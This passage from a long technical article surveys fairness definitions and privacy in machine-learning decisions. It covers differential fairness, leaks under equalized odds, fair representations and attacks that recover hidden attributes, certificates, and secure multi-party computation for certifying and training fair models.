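 loses a fifth of all customers without HIV in this example, though Dwork and colleagues describe the lost business as small. The loss is small only when the targeted subgroup is a small part of the protected group.

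One response is to require similar outcome rates for every combination of protected attributes. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) propose such a rule, called differential fairness. For any outcome and any two combinations, such as Black women and white men, people in one group may receive the outcome at most e^ε times as often as people in the other. By Bayes' rule, seeing a person's outcome can then change the vendor's odds that the person belongs to one group rather than the other by at most the same factor. Foulds and colleagues explicitly present this as protection against an untrusted vendor.

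Because the rule limits ratios, it also limits group differences in rare outcomes. In an illustrative set of university admissions figures, one combination of race and gender has a 93% admission rate and another has 69%, a factor of only 1.35. But their rejection rates are 7% and 31%, so a rejection shifts the odds between the two combinations by a factor of 4.5. The largest factor is 1.3 for gender alone and 2.4 for race alone. Foulds and colleagues prove that a limit on the combinations always also holds for each attribute separately.

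However, the regulator has to know which attributes to list. If it lists only HIV, the advertisement above passes perfectly. If it also lists AIDS, the advertisement fails for every value of ε, because it reaches half of the people with AIDS and nobody who has HIV without AIDS. Privacy is also guaranteed only if the vendor's beliefs about the population are among those the regulator allowed for.

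The rule is also hard to satisfy in practice. Foulds and colleagues trained a classifier on US census data with a target of ε = 0, but its yes-or-no decisions could still shift the odds between some combinations by a factor of 5, compared with 8 for an ordinary classifier. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.1%.

### Learning from who responds

An advertiser also sees who clicks. In what Dwork and colleagues call subset targeting, the advertiser shows an advertisement for a product to members of S who are likely to want it and to non-members who are very unlikely to want it. Both groups see the advertisement at the same rate, but nearly all the clicks come from S.

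Suppose S has 1,000 members in a population of 10,000, and the advertisement reaches 10% of each group. If half of the 100 members who see it click, but only 1% of the 900 non-members do, the advertiser gets 50 clicks from members and 9 from non-members. Someone who clicks therefore has an 85% chance of belonging to S, compared with 10% for someone who sees the advertisement.

A similarity metric that puts people with the same interest in the product close together would make this selection harder, because interested non-members would have to see the advertisement too. If members of S are more interested in the product, though, their clicks will still reveal something about their membership even when everyone sees the advertisement. The Lipschitz condition covers anything the vendor does with an outcome, but a click also depends on the person who received that outcome.

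### Equalized odds reveals differences in base rates

Equalized odds allows groups to have different acceptance rates if their actual outcomes differ, and these rates leak information. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another would repay a loan. A lender approves 80% of would-be repayers and 20% of would-be defaulters in both groups, so its approval rates are

first group: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%
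second group: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%

If the groups are the same size, about 60% of approved applicants and about 42% of refused applicants come from the first group. The gap of 18 percentage points is the difference between the true and false positive rates (0.6) multiplied by the difference in repayment rates (0.3). It disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or the lender's decisions are unrelated to repayment. Aalmoes and colleagues prove this in general and consider both conditions unlikely in practice. In three of their datasets, the groups' actual outcomes differed by between 5 and 27 percentage points.

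Equalized odds limits this leak, because a decision then reveals a person's group only through what it reveals about repayment. In the example, learning that someone would repay doubles the odds that they belong to the first group, while learning that they were approved multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. A lender that later sees who repays will learn more about people's groups from repayment than from its own decisions.

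How much an outcome reveals about a person's group also depends on what the vendor already knows. *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers* (2019) therefore proposes a rule that requires each outcome to be about equally likely for members and non-members of a group who share the same known features. The vendor learns nothing new about anyone's group from a decision computed entirely from features it already holds, even if the groups' approval rates are far apart, though those features may already have revealed the group.

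### What the Lipschitz condition hides

Dwork and colleagues ended their discussion of HIV by asking whether the Lipschitz condition, with a suitable metric, would hide information better than parity. They had not pursued the question. Bayes' rule gives part of the answer for the log-ratio version of the condition. Suppose the vendor is trying to tell whether a visitor is person x or person y. After outcome a, its odds are

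P(x | a) / P(y | a) = [M(x)(a) / M(y)(a)] × [P(x) / P(y)]

The condition limits the first ratio on the right to e^d(x, y), so a single outcome can shift the odds by at most this factor. At distance 0.2 the factor is 1.22, which could raise an even chance to 55%. This limit holds whatever the vendor believed beforehand. Total variation doesn't limit the shift in this way, because it can allow one of the two people to have no chance of acceptance, in which case an acceptance rules that person out.

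In the HIV example, suppose the metric puts people with AIDS within 0.2 of everyone else. The advertisement can then reach people with AIDS at no more than 1.22 times the rate for others, so the chance that a viewer has AIDS rises from 0.2% to at most 0.24%, instead of 1%. A suitable metric can hide more than parity does, but only if its designer knew to protect people with AIDS and the task allows it. It makes sense to treat people with and without AIDS alike for a credit card offer, but a metric for allocating AIDS treatment should put them far apart, and the outcome will reveal who is ill.

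Privacy researchers have studied this kind of protection under the name d-privacy, which is the log-ratio Lipschitz condition applied to secrets of any kind. *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, by Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, cites the fairness work as closely related. It proves that if a vendor already knows the secret lies in some neighbourhood, an outcome changes the vendor's relative beliefs within that neighbourhood by a factor of at most e to the power of the largest distance between two secrets in it. The vendor may still be able to tell apart secrets that are far from each other. For instance, a phone service may learn that someone is in Paris rather than New York without learning which building they are in.

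For fair decisions, the theorem means that a person's group stays hidden only if the metric places people from other groups near that person. A credit metric may place a low-scoring member of S near low-scoring non-members but far from high-scoring ones. The outcome can then reveal that the person's score is low, which is a clue to their group if low scores are more common in S.

It is also unclear how small the distances should be. *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?* (2017) objects that a limit on the change in odds is hard to translate into "enough privacy", and finds no consensus on the right value. *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy* (Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati, 2015) reports that values considered small range from 0.01 to the natural logarithm of 4. The lower value allows almost no change in the odds, while the upper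 one could let an even chance become 80%.

### Repeated decisions reveal more

A website may make a new decision at every visit. If the data owner draws each outcome independently, the ratios multiply, and n decisions at distance d can multiply the odds by up to e^(n × d). Ten decisions at distance 0.2 can multiply them by up to e^2, or about 7.4, which is enough to turn an even chance into 88%. Differential privacy weakens with repeated use in the same way.

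This worst case is rare. Suppose the acceptance chances are 55% and 45%, the widest gap this distance allows. A shift of 7.4 towards the first person then requires ten acceptances in a row, which that person has only a 0.25% chance of getting. Acceptances and refusals usually largely offset each other, so the typical shift after ten decisions is only about 1.2. The typical shift reaches 7 after about a hundred decisions, but an advertising network could easily make that many about one person.

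The data owner can prevent this by drawing an outcome once and reusing it, as long as the task and the person's data stay the same. For places that people visit often, such as their homes, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues instead build a "fence" around an area and set the distance between all points inside it to zero. Repeated use can eventually reveal the fenced area but never the point within it. A regulator could set the distance between all applicants in the same credit band to zero. The vendor might then eventually learn an applicant's band, but nothing more about their group than the band reveals.

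Parity can fail after two decisions. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example in which everyone in group B is moderately qualified and has a 75% chance of acceptance. Half of group A is highly qualified and certain of acceptance, while the other half has a 50% chance. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 75%, so one decision reveals nothing about an applicant's group. If everyone applies twice, 93.75% of B but only 87.5% of A get at least one acceptance. Two refusals are therefore twice as common in A as in B, and a vendor that sees an applicant refused twice can double its odds that the applicant is from A.

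Competition between vendors creates another leak. Suppose two people are identical as job candidates, so their distance for the job is zero, and an employer bids for each with a probability of 50%. A seller of household goods bids for the first person with a probability of 60% and for the second with a probability of 20%, and it always outbids the employer when it bids. The job advertisement then reaches the first person with a probability of 20% and the second with a probability of 40%. Learning that the advertisement was shown therefore still doubles the odds that the viewer is the second person rather than the first.

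Dwork and Ilvento describe how this could harm mothers. If sellers of household goods outbid an employer for new mothers, the employer may restore equal rates between men and women by bidding more for women in general. Its advertisements will then go mostly to women who are not mothers. The employer may be unable to detect this, since it might not be allowed to collect parental status. Dwork and Ilvento propose that the advertising platform choose one advertiser at random before running that advertiser's classifier. In the example with two job candidates, an equal draw gives each of them a 25% chance of seeing the job advertisement, so seeing it no longer distinguishes them. However, this method leaves some advertising slots unused.

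Random selection at one stage does not stop a later decision from distinguishing similar people if that decision depends on who else was selected. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, consider a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Two similar candidates may have the same chance of being hired, but the company can always place the first with stronger colleagues and the second with weaker ones. Each stage treats similar people similarly among those it compares, but only the second candidate gets promoted. The promotion therefore distinguishes the two with certainty, however similar they are. To prevent this, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan require similar candidates to have similar chances of joining each kind of team, where the kinds depend on how the company may later score team members.

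## Can the data be cleaned before the vendor receives them?

A data owner that releases only outcomes has to make every decision on the vendor's behalf. Many vendors would rather have the records and build their own models, but ordinary records contain redundant encodings of people's protected attributes. The data owner can try to remove these by passing each record through a transformation that keeps useful information but hides the person's group. The vendor receives only the result, called a fair representation. If the transformation works, the vendor can't treat the groups differently, however it uses the cleaned records.

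### A division of labour

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) uses lending as an example. The data owner is a credit bureau, the vendor is a bank, and the regulator is a government authority. The bureau learns a transformation from people's records and protected attributes, then uses it to clean each new applicant's record before the bank sees it. The bureau tells the regulator how unfair a decision based on the cleaned records could be, and tells the bank how much useful information the cleaning has removed. The bureau doesn't need the bank's data on who repaid earlier loans, so the bank can keep them private.

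In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) consider this separation of roles the only advantage unique to fair representations. A lender that everyone trusts can make its own decisions fair with simpler methods.

The vendor still has to connect the cleaned records to its own data. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) suggest in *Fair Representation* that the vendor could match the cleaned records to records of loan losses by name, email address or social security number. But names alone reveal a good deal about race, so a vendor that receives them has little need to infer race from the cleaned records.

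Cleaned data can still allow unfair decisions when the vendor combines them with other data. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair alone and allow the greatest possible unfairness together. Suppose each cleaned record contains a random digit, 0 or 1, and the vendor's own files contain another. If the two digits match for every member of a group and for nobody else, neither digit alone reveals anything about membership, but the two together reveal it exactly.

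### Sorting people into prototypes

The first method came from Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. They wanted to avoid two difficulties in the scheme of Dwork and colleagues, which needs a similarity metric from the start and has no procedure for newcomers. Their data owner describes everyone in terms of K prototypes, which are invented people with a value for every feature. Person x belongs to prototype v_k with probability

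P(k | x) = e^(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ e^(−d(x, v_j)), summed over all prototypes j

Here d is a squared distance that gives each feature its own weight. A computer adjusts the prototypes and the weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

L = A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y

- L_z measures unfairness. For each prototype, it takes the average probability among members of the protected group and among everyone else, and adds up the differences.
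- L_x measures lost information. It is the squared error from rebuilding each person's record as a weighted average of the prototypes.
- L_y measures bad predictions. Each prototype has a score between 0 and 1, and a person's predicted chance of, say, repaying is the weighted average of these scores.

The three A's are numbers that set how much each goal matters. The weights in d can also differ between groups, so the same feature can count for more in one group than in the other.

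If L_z is zero, both groups are spread over the prototypes in the same proportions. The Adult dataset contains US census records and is a standard test for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. On this dataset, the largest difference between men and women on any prototype was 0.27 percentage points. Zemel and colleagues then used the same representation to predict age instead of income. Compared with using the original records, accuracy fell by less than 7%, and the gap between men's and women's rates fell by more than 97%.

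Zemel and colleagues derive equal treatment for a vendor that takes a weighted average of the probabilities, but the result may not hold if the vendor uses another rule. Suppose there are two prototypes, and every member of the group has probabilities of 50% and 50%. Half of the non-members have 90% and 10%, and the other half have 10% and 90%. Both groups average 50% on each prototype, so L_z is zero. But a vendor that refuses everyone with a 50–50 split refuses every member and no non-members.

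The data owner can prevent this by drawing one prototype at random for each person and releasing only its number. Any rule the vendor applies to that number then gives both groups nearly the same rates. With ten prototypes and a difference between groups of at most 0.27 points on each, the gap cannot exceed about 1.4 points. The vendor loses detail, though, because it can distinguish only ten kinds of people.

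### Training against an adversary

Later methods use neural networks and try to find the leaks during training. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, have in mind two kinds of vendor. One cares only about accurate predictions, and the other wants to discriminate. They train four networks together:

- The encoder f turns a person's record into a list of numbers, z.
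- The classifier g predicts the outcome from z, as the first kind of vendor would.
- The decoder k tries to rebuild the original record from z and the protected attribute.
- The adversary h tries to guess the protected attribute from z, as the second kind of vendor would.

The objective is

minimise over f, g and k, and maximise over h: α × L_C + β × L_Dec + γ × L_Adv

L_C and L_Dec are the errors of the classifier and the decoder. The adversary's score, L_Adv, is 1 minus the share of members it gets wrong minus the share of non-members it gets wrong. A perfect adversary scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0. Counting errors separately within each group stops the adversary from scoring well by ignoring a small group.

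Training alternates between adjusting the encoder, classifier and decoder slightly to reduce the total, with the adversary fixed, and adjusting the adversary slightly to increase it. After training, the data owner keeps only the encoder. The decoder is useful when nobody knows what the vendor will predict, because without it the encoder tends to discard everything irrelevant to the training task. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the encoder has to hide the attribute separately among people who would repay and people who would default.

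Madras and colleagues tested this on medical and insurance records for more than 60,000 patients, where the protected attribute was being over 70. They trained the encoder without the vendor's tasks, then had ordinary networks predict which patients had claimed for each of ten medical conditions. They measured unfairness by adding the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates. Average unfairness over the ten tasks was 0.26 with the original records and 0.16 with the cleaned ones. The cleaned records gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks, but unfairness on one task was still 0.44.

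A newly trained adversary correctly identified the patients' age group 76.1% of the time from the cleaned data and 78.7% of the time from a representation trained without any fairness goal. Always guessing the more common group would have been right about 74% of the time, so the method removed a little over half of the adversary's advantage over guessing.

### A limit on every possible decision

McNamara and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers any decision the vendor makes from the cleaned records alone. It uses the balanced error rate, which is the share of each group that a predictor gets wrong, averaged over the two groups. Guessing gives 0.5. The guarantee is

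parity gap ≤ 1 − 2 × (lowest balanced error rate of any predictor)

The proof treats the vendor's decision as a guess about a person's group and, like Aalmoes and colleagues, links the gap in approval rates to the accuracy of that guess. If a lender approves 50% of one group and 30% of the other, guessing the group from its decisions gives a balanced error rate of 0.40. A larger gap would make the guess more accurate, so if no predictor can achieve a balanced error rate below 0.40, no lender can create a gap above 20 percentage points.

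If somebody later finds a predictor with an error rate of 0.30, the limit rises to at least 40 points. A vendor that wants to discriminate can reach 40 points by using the predictor to decide whom to approve. In the method of Madras and colleagues, the adversary's score equals 1 − 2 × its balanced error rate, so training the adversary amounts to searching for this limit.

The limit applies to the gap between the groups' rates, not to their ratio. McNamara and colleagues show that the largest possible ratio depends on the most revealing cleaned record. Suppose the groups are the same size and people with one unusual record have an 80% chance of being members. If a vendor makes offers only to those people, members receive offers at four times the rate of non-members, even if very few people have that record.

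### The cost of mistrust

Cleaning can also remove information that an honest lender would have used well. McNamara and colleagues call the resulting loss the cost of mistrust. They score each decision rule by

R = (loss from wrong predictions) − λ × (loss from wrong guesses about the group)

The second term again treats the decision as a guess about the group, and λ sets the weight given to fairness. Lower scores are better, so a good rule predicts the outcome well and the group badly. The cost of mistrust is the best possible score with the cleaned records minus the best possible score with the originals.

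This cost is zero if cleaning merges only people whom a trusted lender would have treated alike, but it can be large if cleaning makes good and bad risks look the same. McNamara and colleagues also prove an upper limit for cases where people with similar records have similar chances of repaying and of belonging to the group. If these chances change by at most l_Y and l_S, respectively, per unit of distance between records, the cost is at most (l_Y + λ × l_S) times the average distance between a person's original and cleaned records. For example, if l_Y and l_S are both 0.5, λ is 1 and the average distance is 0.1, the cost is at most 0.1.

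They tested the method on 32,561 people in the Adult data, with gender as the protected attribute, and on 7,214 records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled. The Florida task was to predict reoffending within two years, and the protected attribute was whether a person was African-American. As they put more weight on hiding the attribute, the estimated worst parity gap fell on both datasets. The cost of mistrust rose, and the cleaning made large changes to more people's records, which made it harder to treat similar people alike. But the loss from wrong predictions rose only slightly, especially on Adult.

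The estimates of the worst gap are less reliable than the theorem because they came from a network the same size as the one the cleaning was trained to fool. A stronger network might have found a larger gap.

As Hardt and colleagues objected, parity rules out perfect predictions when the groups' actual outcomes differ. In the Adult data, 30.8% of men and 11.1% of women earned over $50,000. A rule that predicts high earnings at the same rate for both groups makes the fewest errors when all its errors are among women, who are about 33% of the sample. Multiplying that share by the 19.7-point gap gives a minimum error rate of about 6.5% across the whole sample. For two equal-sized groups with repayment rates of 60% and 30%, the minimum is 15%.

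Ordinary models already misclassify about 15% of the Adult data, so a minimum error of 6.5% need not make them any worse. This may help explain why the loss there was so small. Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for the cleaned records themselves. When base rates differ, no representation can hide group membership completely and still predict the outcome perfectly.

### Why passing one test proves little

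The guarantee depends on the lowest error rate any predictor can achieve, but a test measures the error rate of only one. If a weak adversary fails to recover the sensitive attribute, the vendor may still succeed, because it may have more data or a better model and has no time limit. McNamara and colleagues add that a vendor interested only in accuracy has a reason to offer a weak predictor for the test, since this makes lightly cleaned records look safe. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* describes certifying such data as a challenge for auditors and regulators.

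Song and Shmatikov (2019) used a stronger test in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. Their attacker could run the encoder and knew the attributes of a set of people half the size of the training data. The attacker used this set to train a network to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. Song and Shmatikov compared adversarial training with a second method, which penalises the encoder for the information its output contains about the attribute.

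| Data and attribute to hide | Guessing | No cleaning | Adversarial training | Information penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health records: age, in nine ranges | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 26.6% |
| UTKFace photographs: race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| FaceScrub photographs: identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Places365 photographs: type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |

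On the health records, adversarial training hid almost nothing about age, yet accuracy on the intended task fell from 84.3% to 80.2%. An earlier study had reported much better protection, but it had tested the output with logistic regression, a simpler model than the adversary used in training. Increasing the weight on censoring didn't reliably help, and on two datasets it made the attacker more accurate.

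Song and Shmatikov also found a way to undo some of the cleaning. They trained a separate network to recognise the attribute in the original data, then learned to convert cleaned representations into this network's internal representations. For race in the UTKFace photographs, this raised the attacker's accuracy from 53.3% to 59.4%, close to the 62.2% achieved without cleaning.

The data owner can also fail to anticipate a sensitive attribute. Song and Shmatikov trained a network to recognise gender using faces of only one race, but its representations revealed the race of new faces about 61% of the time. Censoring couldn't have prevented this, because it needs examples of the attribute it is supposed to hide.

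Cerrato and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for such failures. If a transformation is deterministic and never gives two different records the same output, it removes no information, because someone who knew the transformation could reverse it. They argue that many common neural networks behave this way even when they output fewer numbers than they take in, though strictly this holds only if no layer merges two records. Such a network may make the sensitive attribute harder to find without removing it.

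A data owner can avoid this problem by adding randomness or by rounding the output so coarsely that different people get identical values. Cerrato and colleagues compared eight cleaning methods on six datasets, running about 110,000 automated searches for the best predictor of the sensitive attribute. At strong fairness settings, the predictors did little better than guessing when the method used randomness or coarse rounding. They often did much better than guessing with the deterministic methods, including adversarial training and the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues.

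Decisions can be fair even when cleaning has failed to remove the sensitive attribute from the data. On the Florida reoffending data, adversarial training produced fairly equal decisions from representations that still revealed the attribute. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that the final classifier may have been too weak to use that information, but a vendor could replace it with a better one.

### Entropy-based training

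*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) trains the encoder to make the adversary uncertain rather than wrong. Making the adversary wrong is risky when there are only two groups, because the vendor could reverse the answers of an adversary that is always wrong and get every one right. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the adversary gives each possible answer a similar probability. The encoder also splits its output into two parts. One part keeps what the task needs, and the other absorbs the private information. The data owner discards the second part after training.

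When an attribute has many values, such as a person's identity, the method focuses on making each person hard to tell apart from the people who look most like them. On CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, the adversary named the right person 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.1% when the method used ordinary entropy. Accuracy at predicting other attributes stayed at 90%. An adversary with about twice the capacity named the right person 0.9% of the time. Both adversaries did better than guessing, which would have been right less than 0.1% of the time.

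The evidence for gender is weaker. On Adult, Klein and Nabi report 85% accuracy for predicting income. Their adversary guessed gender with 62% accuracy, lower than for any of the seven rival methods they list. But men make up about 67% of the Adult sample that McNamara and colleagues used, so always answering "male" would do better than this adversary. Its low accuracy is therefore little evidence that gender is hidden. In another of Klein and Nabi's tests on Adult, the income predictions had a parity gap of 0.13. By the formula above, an attacker could guess gender from those predictions alone with a balanced error rate of 0.435, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, so the cleaned data had not hidden gender completely. Klein and Nabi say that guarantees against every unseen attacker are impossible.

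### New populations and unknown tasks

Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can achieve, for every population, what Zemel and colleagues hoped for: cleaned records that any vendor could put into any classifier and get a fair result. If a rule accepts some people and refuses others, there is an accepted person from one group and a refused person from the other. In a population made up of people like these two, the rule accepts all of one group and none of the other.

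Less extreme changes cause the same problem. Lechner and colleagues imagine a data owner that cleans the records of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another. A bank branch then receives 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. Parity compares rates within each group, so the new ratio alone does no harm, but a change in the kinds of people who apply can. Suppose half of each group had a "high" cleaned record in the original data, but at this branch 80% of one group and 40% of the other do. A lender that approves only people with high records then has a gap of 40 percentage points between the groups' approval rates.

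Cleaning the data cannot guarantee equalized odds for every task, even when the population stays the same. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay a loan, while half of each group would claim on an insurance policy, independently of repayment. If the cleaned records allow perfect predictions of both, an insurer can use the repayment prediction to choose its customers. It then accepts 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, both among people who would claim and among those who wouldn't, which violates equalized odds. Lechner and colleagues prove that this conflict arises for any two different tasks unless the groups have equal base rates on both.

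Hiding the group completely doesn't guarantee equalized odds, even on one task. Shen and colleagues explain that an attribute can be hidden in the population as a whole but visible among people with the same outcome. Suppose half of each group would repay, and the cleaned record is a single digit, which is 1 for people who would repay in the first group and for people who would default in the second. Half of each group has a 1, so the digit reveals nothing about membership. But a lender that approves everyone with a 1 accepts only people who would repay from the first group and only people who would default from the second. Dwork and colleagues list this in their catalogue as the self-fulfilling prophecy.

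That digit is useless for predicting repayment across the whole population, and Shen and colleagues use this in their reply. They prove that if cleaned records hide the group well and predict the outcome well, every decision based on them must come close to satisfying equalized odds. They argue that the remaining tasks matter less because a vendor is unlikely to use inaccurate predictions. That is reasonable for a vendor seeking profit, but a vendor that wants to discriminate may accept them.

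### Certificates

A certificate provides a calculated limit in place of a failed attack. For equalized odds, Shen and colleagues calculate the largest possible gap with a linear program of 32 variables. Its inputs are the groups' sizes and base rates, the largest possible parity gap, and a measure of how well the cleaned records predict the outcome. A data owner that doesn't know the vendor's task can't supply all of these in advance, so each task requires a new calculation.

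Parity is easier to certify if the cleaned record can take only a few values. Suppose the data owner puts everyone in one of four clusters and releases only the cluster:

| Cluster | Share of members | Share of non-members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 30% |

The vendor can produce a gap of at most 10 percentage points, which it does by accepting cluster 1 and refusing cluster 4, however it treats the other two. A more sophisticated predictor can't widen the gap, because people in the same cluster look identical to it. The data owner has to add a margin for sampling error, but with 10,000 people from each group, each share would typically be off by less than half a percentage point.

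Cerrato and colleagues cite a method of this kind, FARE (2023), which sorts people into clusters and provides certificates. Another approach, fair normalizing flows (2021), uses reversible transformations whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Cleaning a record this way requires the person's protected attribute, so the data owner has to keep collecting it from every applicant. Any such certificate also applies only to the population the data owner sampled, so a bank that opens a branch in a different town needs a new one.

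## Can a fair model be trained on attributes that nobody can read?

A data owner can classify people on the vendor's behalf or clean their records only if it knows everyone's protected attributes. If no data owner knows them, either someone has to collect them for this purpose, or the vendor has to make its model fair without anyone reading them.

### A third party that holds the attributes

Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed the simpler option in *Fairer Machine Learning in the Real World* (2017). A trusted third party would store the data needed to discover discrimination and build fairness constraints into the vendor's model, according to Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning*. The UK government has since explored similar "data intermediaries", as RTAU's *enabling responsible access to demographic data for algorithmic bias detection*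 (2022) describes.

*Blind Justice*, which Veale later wrote with Kilbertus and colleagues, points out two weaknesses in the plan. People must reveal their attributes to the third party, which can be hacked even if it is honest. The vendor must also reveal its model, which it may regard as a trade secret.

### Computing with split secrets

Multi-party computation avoids both disclosures. The field began in 1982 with Andrew Yao's puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without telling each other how much they have. In *Blind Justice*, the two parties are the vendor and the regulator, and the secrets are people's protected attributes.

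The method relies on additive secret sharing. Suppose a woman's attribute is 1 if she belongs to a protected group and 0 if she doesn't, and numbers wrap round at 100, as hours do at 12. If she is a member, her browser picks a random number, say 37, and sends it to the regulator. It sends the vendor 1 − 37, which wraps round to 64. Adding the two shares gives 101, which wraps round to 1. The vendor learns nothing from 64 alone, because the regulator's share would be 37 if she were a member and 36 if she weren't, and these are equally likely. The real system wraps round at 2^64 instead of 100.

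The parties can add secrets without communicating, because each adds only its own shares. Suppose the vendor holds the shares 64, 15 and 90 for three people, and the regulator holds 37, 85 and 11. Keeping only the last two digits, the vendor's shares add up to 69 and the regulator's to 33. These two totals add up to 102, which becomes 2, so two of the three people are members, but neither party knows which two.

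Multiplying two secrets, x and y, takes more work. The parties first prepare two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, all split into shares. They then reveal e = x − a and f = y − b, which disclose nothing because a and b are random. The product is

x × y = e × f + f × a + e × b + c

Each party can calculate its share of the right-hand side on its own, and only one party adds e × f. For example, if x = 1, y = 3, a = 12 and b = 7, then c = 84, e = 89 and f = 96. The four terms are 44, 52, 23 and 84, which add up to 203, or 3 modulo 100.

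Each such multiplication needs a round of messages and a fresh set of a, b and c. The parties can prepare the sets in advance because they don't depend on anyone's data. Comparisons and other non-linear functions take many more steps. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) still describes non-linear functions as the demanding part.

### Certifying, training and verifying

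Kilbertus and colleagues use this method for three tasks. In two of them, certification and training, people split their protected attributes between the vendor and the regulator, and send the rest of their data in readable form to only one of those parties.

| Task | The vendor enters | The regulator enters | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certify a model | The model and its shares of the attributes | People's other data and its shares of the attributes | The regulator learns whether the model is fair and, if so, receives its signature |
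| Train a fair model | People's other data and its shares of the attributes | Its shares of the attributes | The vendor receives the model |
| Verify a decision | The model | One person's other data, the decision and the signature | The regulator learns whether the signature and the decision match |

The signature is a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's parameters. In practice, a different model has a different hash, and the regulator can't recover the model from its hash. The parties calculate the hash inside the joint computation, so the regulator never sees the parameters. This adds only a fraction of a second.

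A regulator can use the signature to catch a bank that switches models after certification. Suppose a woman who was refused a mortgage sends the regulator her data and the refusal, and the bank has to enter a model into the check. If the bank enters the model it really used, the hash won't match the certified model's. If it enters the certified model, and that model would have accepted her, the decision won't match the refusal she received. The check doesn't require her protected attributes.

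The regulator receives nothing from the training task, so a vendor must have the finished model certified before anyone can contest its decisions in this way.

During training, the vendor can still read everything except the protected attributes. Kilbertus concedes that the vendor could infer those attributes from the other data, a problem known as redundant encoding. People can instead split all their data into shares that neither the vendor nor the regulator can read alone, which roughly doubles the computation. The vendor then sees only the finished model, though the model may also leak information. The vendor can no longer explore the data, and the regulator can no longer check that people's information is correct.

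### What the constraint guarantees

Kilbertus and colleagues aim to satisfy the p%-rule, which requires the lower of two groups' acceptance rates to be at least p% of the higher. If p is 80 and the model accepts 50% of men, it must accept at least 40% of women. The rule is hard to optimise directly, so they use an approximation from Zafar and colleagues.

The model gives each person i a score s_i, a weighted sum of their features, and accepts people who score above zero. Let z_i be 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for others, and let z̄ be the group's share of the n people. The constraint limits the covariance between membership and score:

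| (1/n) × Σ (z_i − z̄) × s_i | ≤ c

The left-hand side equals z̄ × (1 − z̄) times the gap between the two groups' average scores. A smaller c is stricter, but the same c allows a much larger gap when one group is small. If c is 0.01, the average scores of two equal-sized groups can differ by at most 0.04, while those of a 1% minority and everyone else can differ by up to about 1.

As with the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues, equal averages don't guarantee equal acceptance rates. If every member scores 0.1 and the non-members are split evenly between 1.1 and −0.9, the covariance is zero, but the model accepts every member and only half of the non-members.

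A vendor can also exploit the constraint. Dividing all the model's weights by ten divides the covariance by ten without changing any decision, apart from rounding. Kilbertus and colleagues saw one of their training methods meet the constraint this way while acceptance rates stayed unequal. Their certification test uses the same formula, so a vendor could shrink an unfair model's weights until it passes. A safer test would count the actual decisions in each group.

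### Why the arithmetic shaped the algorithm

Computers normally store fractions as floating-point numbers, which can be very large or very small. Multiplying two of these took more than 15 milliseconds in the multi-party systems of the time, so scoring the 16,384 people in the Adult census sample once, with 51 features each, would have taken about three and a half hours. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore used fixed-point numbers, with 16 bits before the point and 16 after it. In this format, numbers above roughly 65,000 overflow and very small ones become zero.

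Zafar and colleagues' own training method involves divisions that easily overflow or underflow in this format. Kilbertus and colleagues replaced it with gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps. Each step reduces

average prediction error + λ × (amount by which the model exceeds the constraint)

The penalty λ grows while the model violates the constraint. The training method replaces the curved logistic function with three straight lines. It processes people in batches of 64 because dividing by a power of two only requires shifting bits, and it splits large sums into blocks to avoid overflow.

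This calculation uses the protected attributes only once. A score is a weighted sum of features, so the parties need only each feature's covariance with group membership, which they calculate in secret at the start and reuse at every step. Equalized odds would take more computation because its constraint requires a new calculation with the attributes at every step.

### Speed and accuracy

The timings below come from a laptop and cover ten passes through the data. They leave out the overnight preparation.

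| Dataset | People | Features | Protected attributes | Certification | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (census income) | 16,384 | 51 | 1 | 0.80 s | 43 min |
| Bank (marketing) | 32,768 | 62 | 1 | 0.83 s | 51 min |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 4,096 | 7 | 7 | 0.29 s | 7 min |
| German (credit) | 512 | 24 | 1 | 0.25 s | 1 min |
| SQF (police stops) | 65,536 | 23 | 1 | 0.77 s | 111 min |

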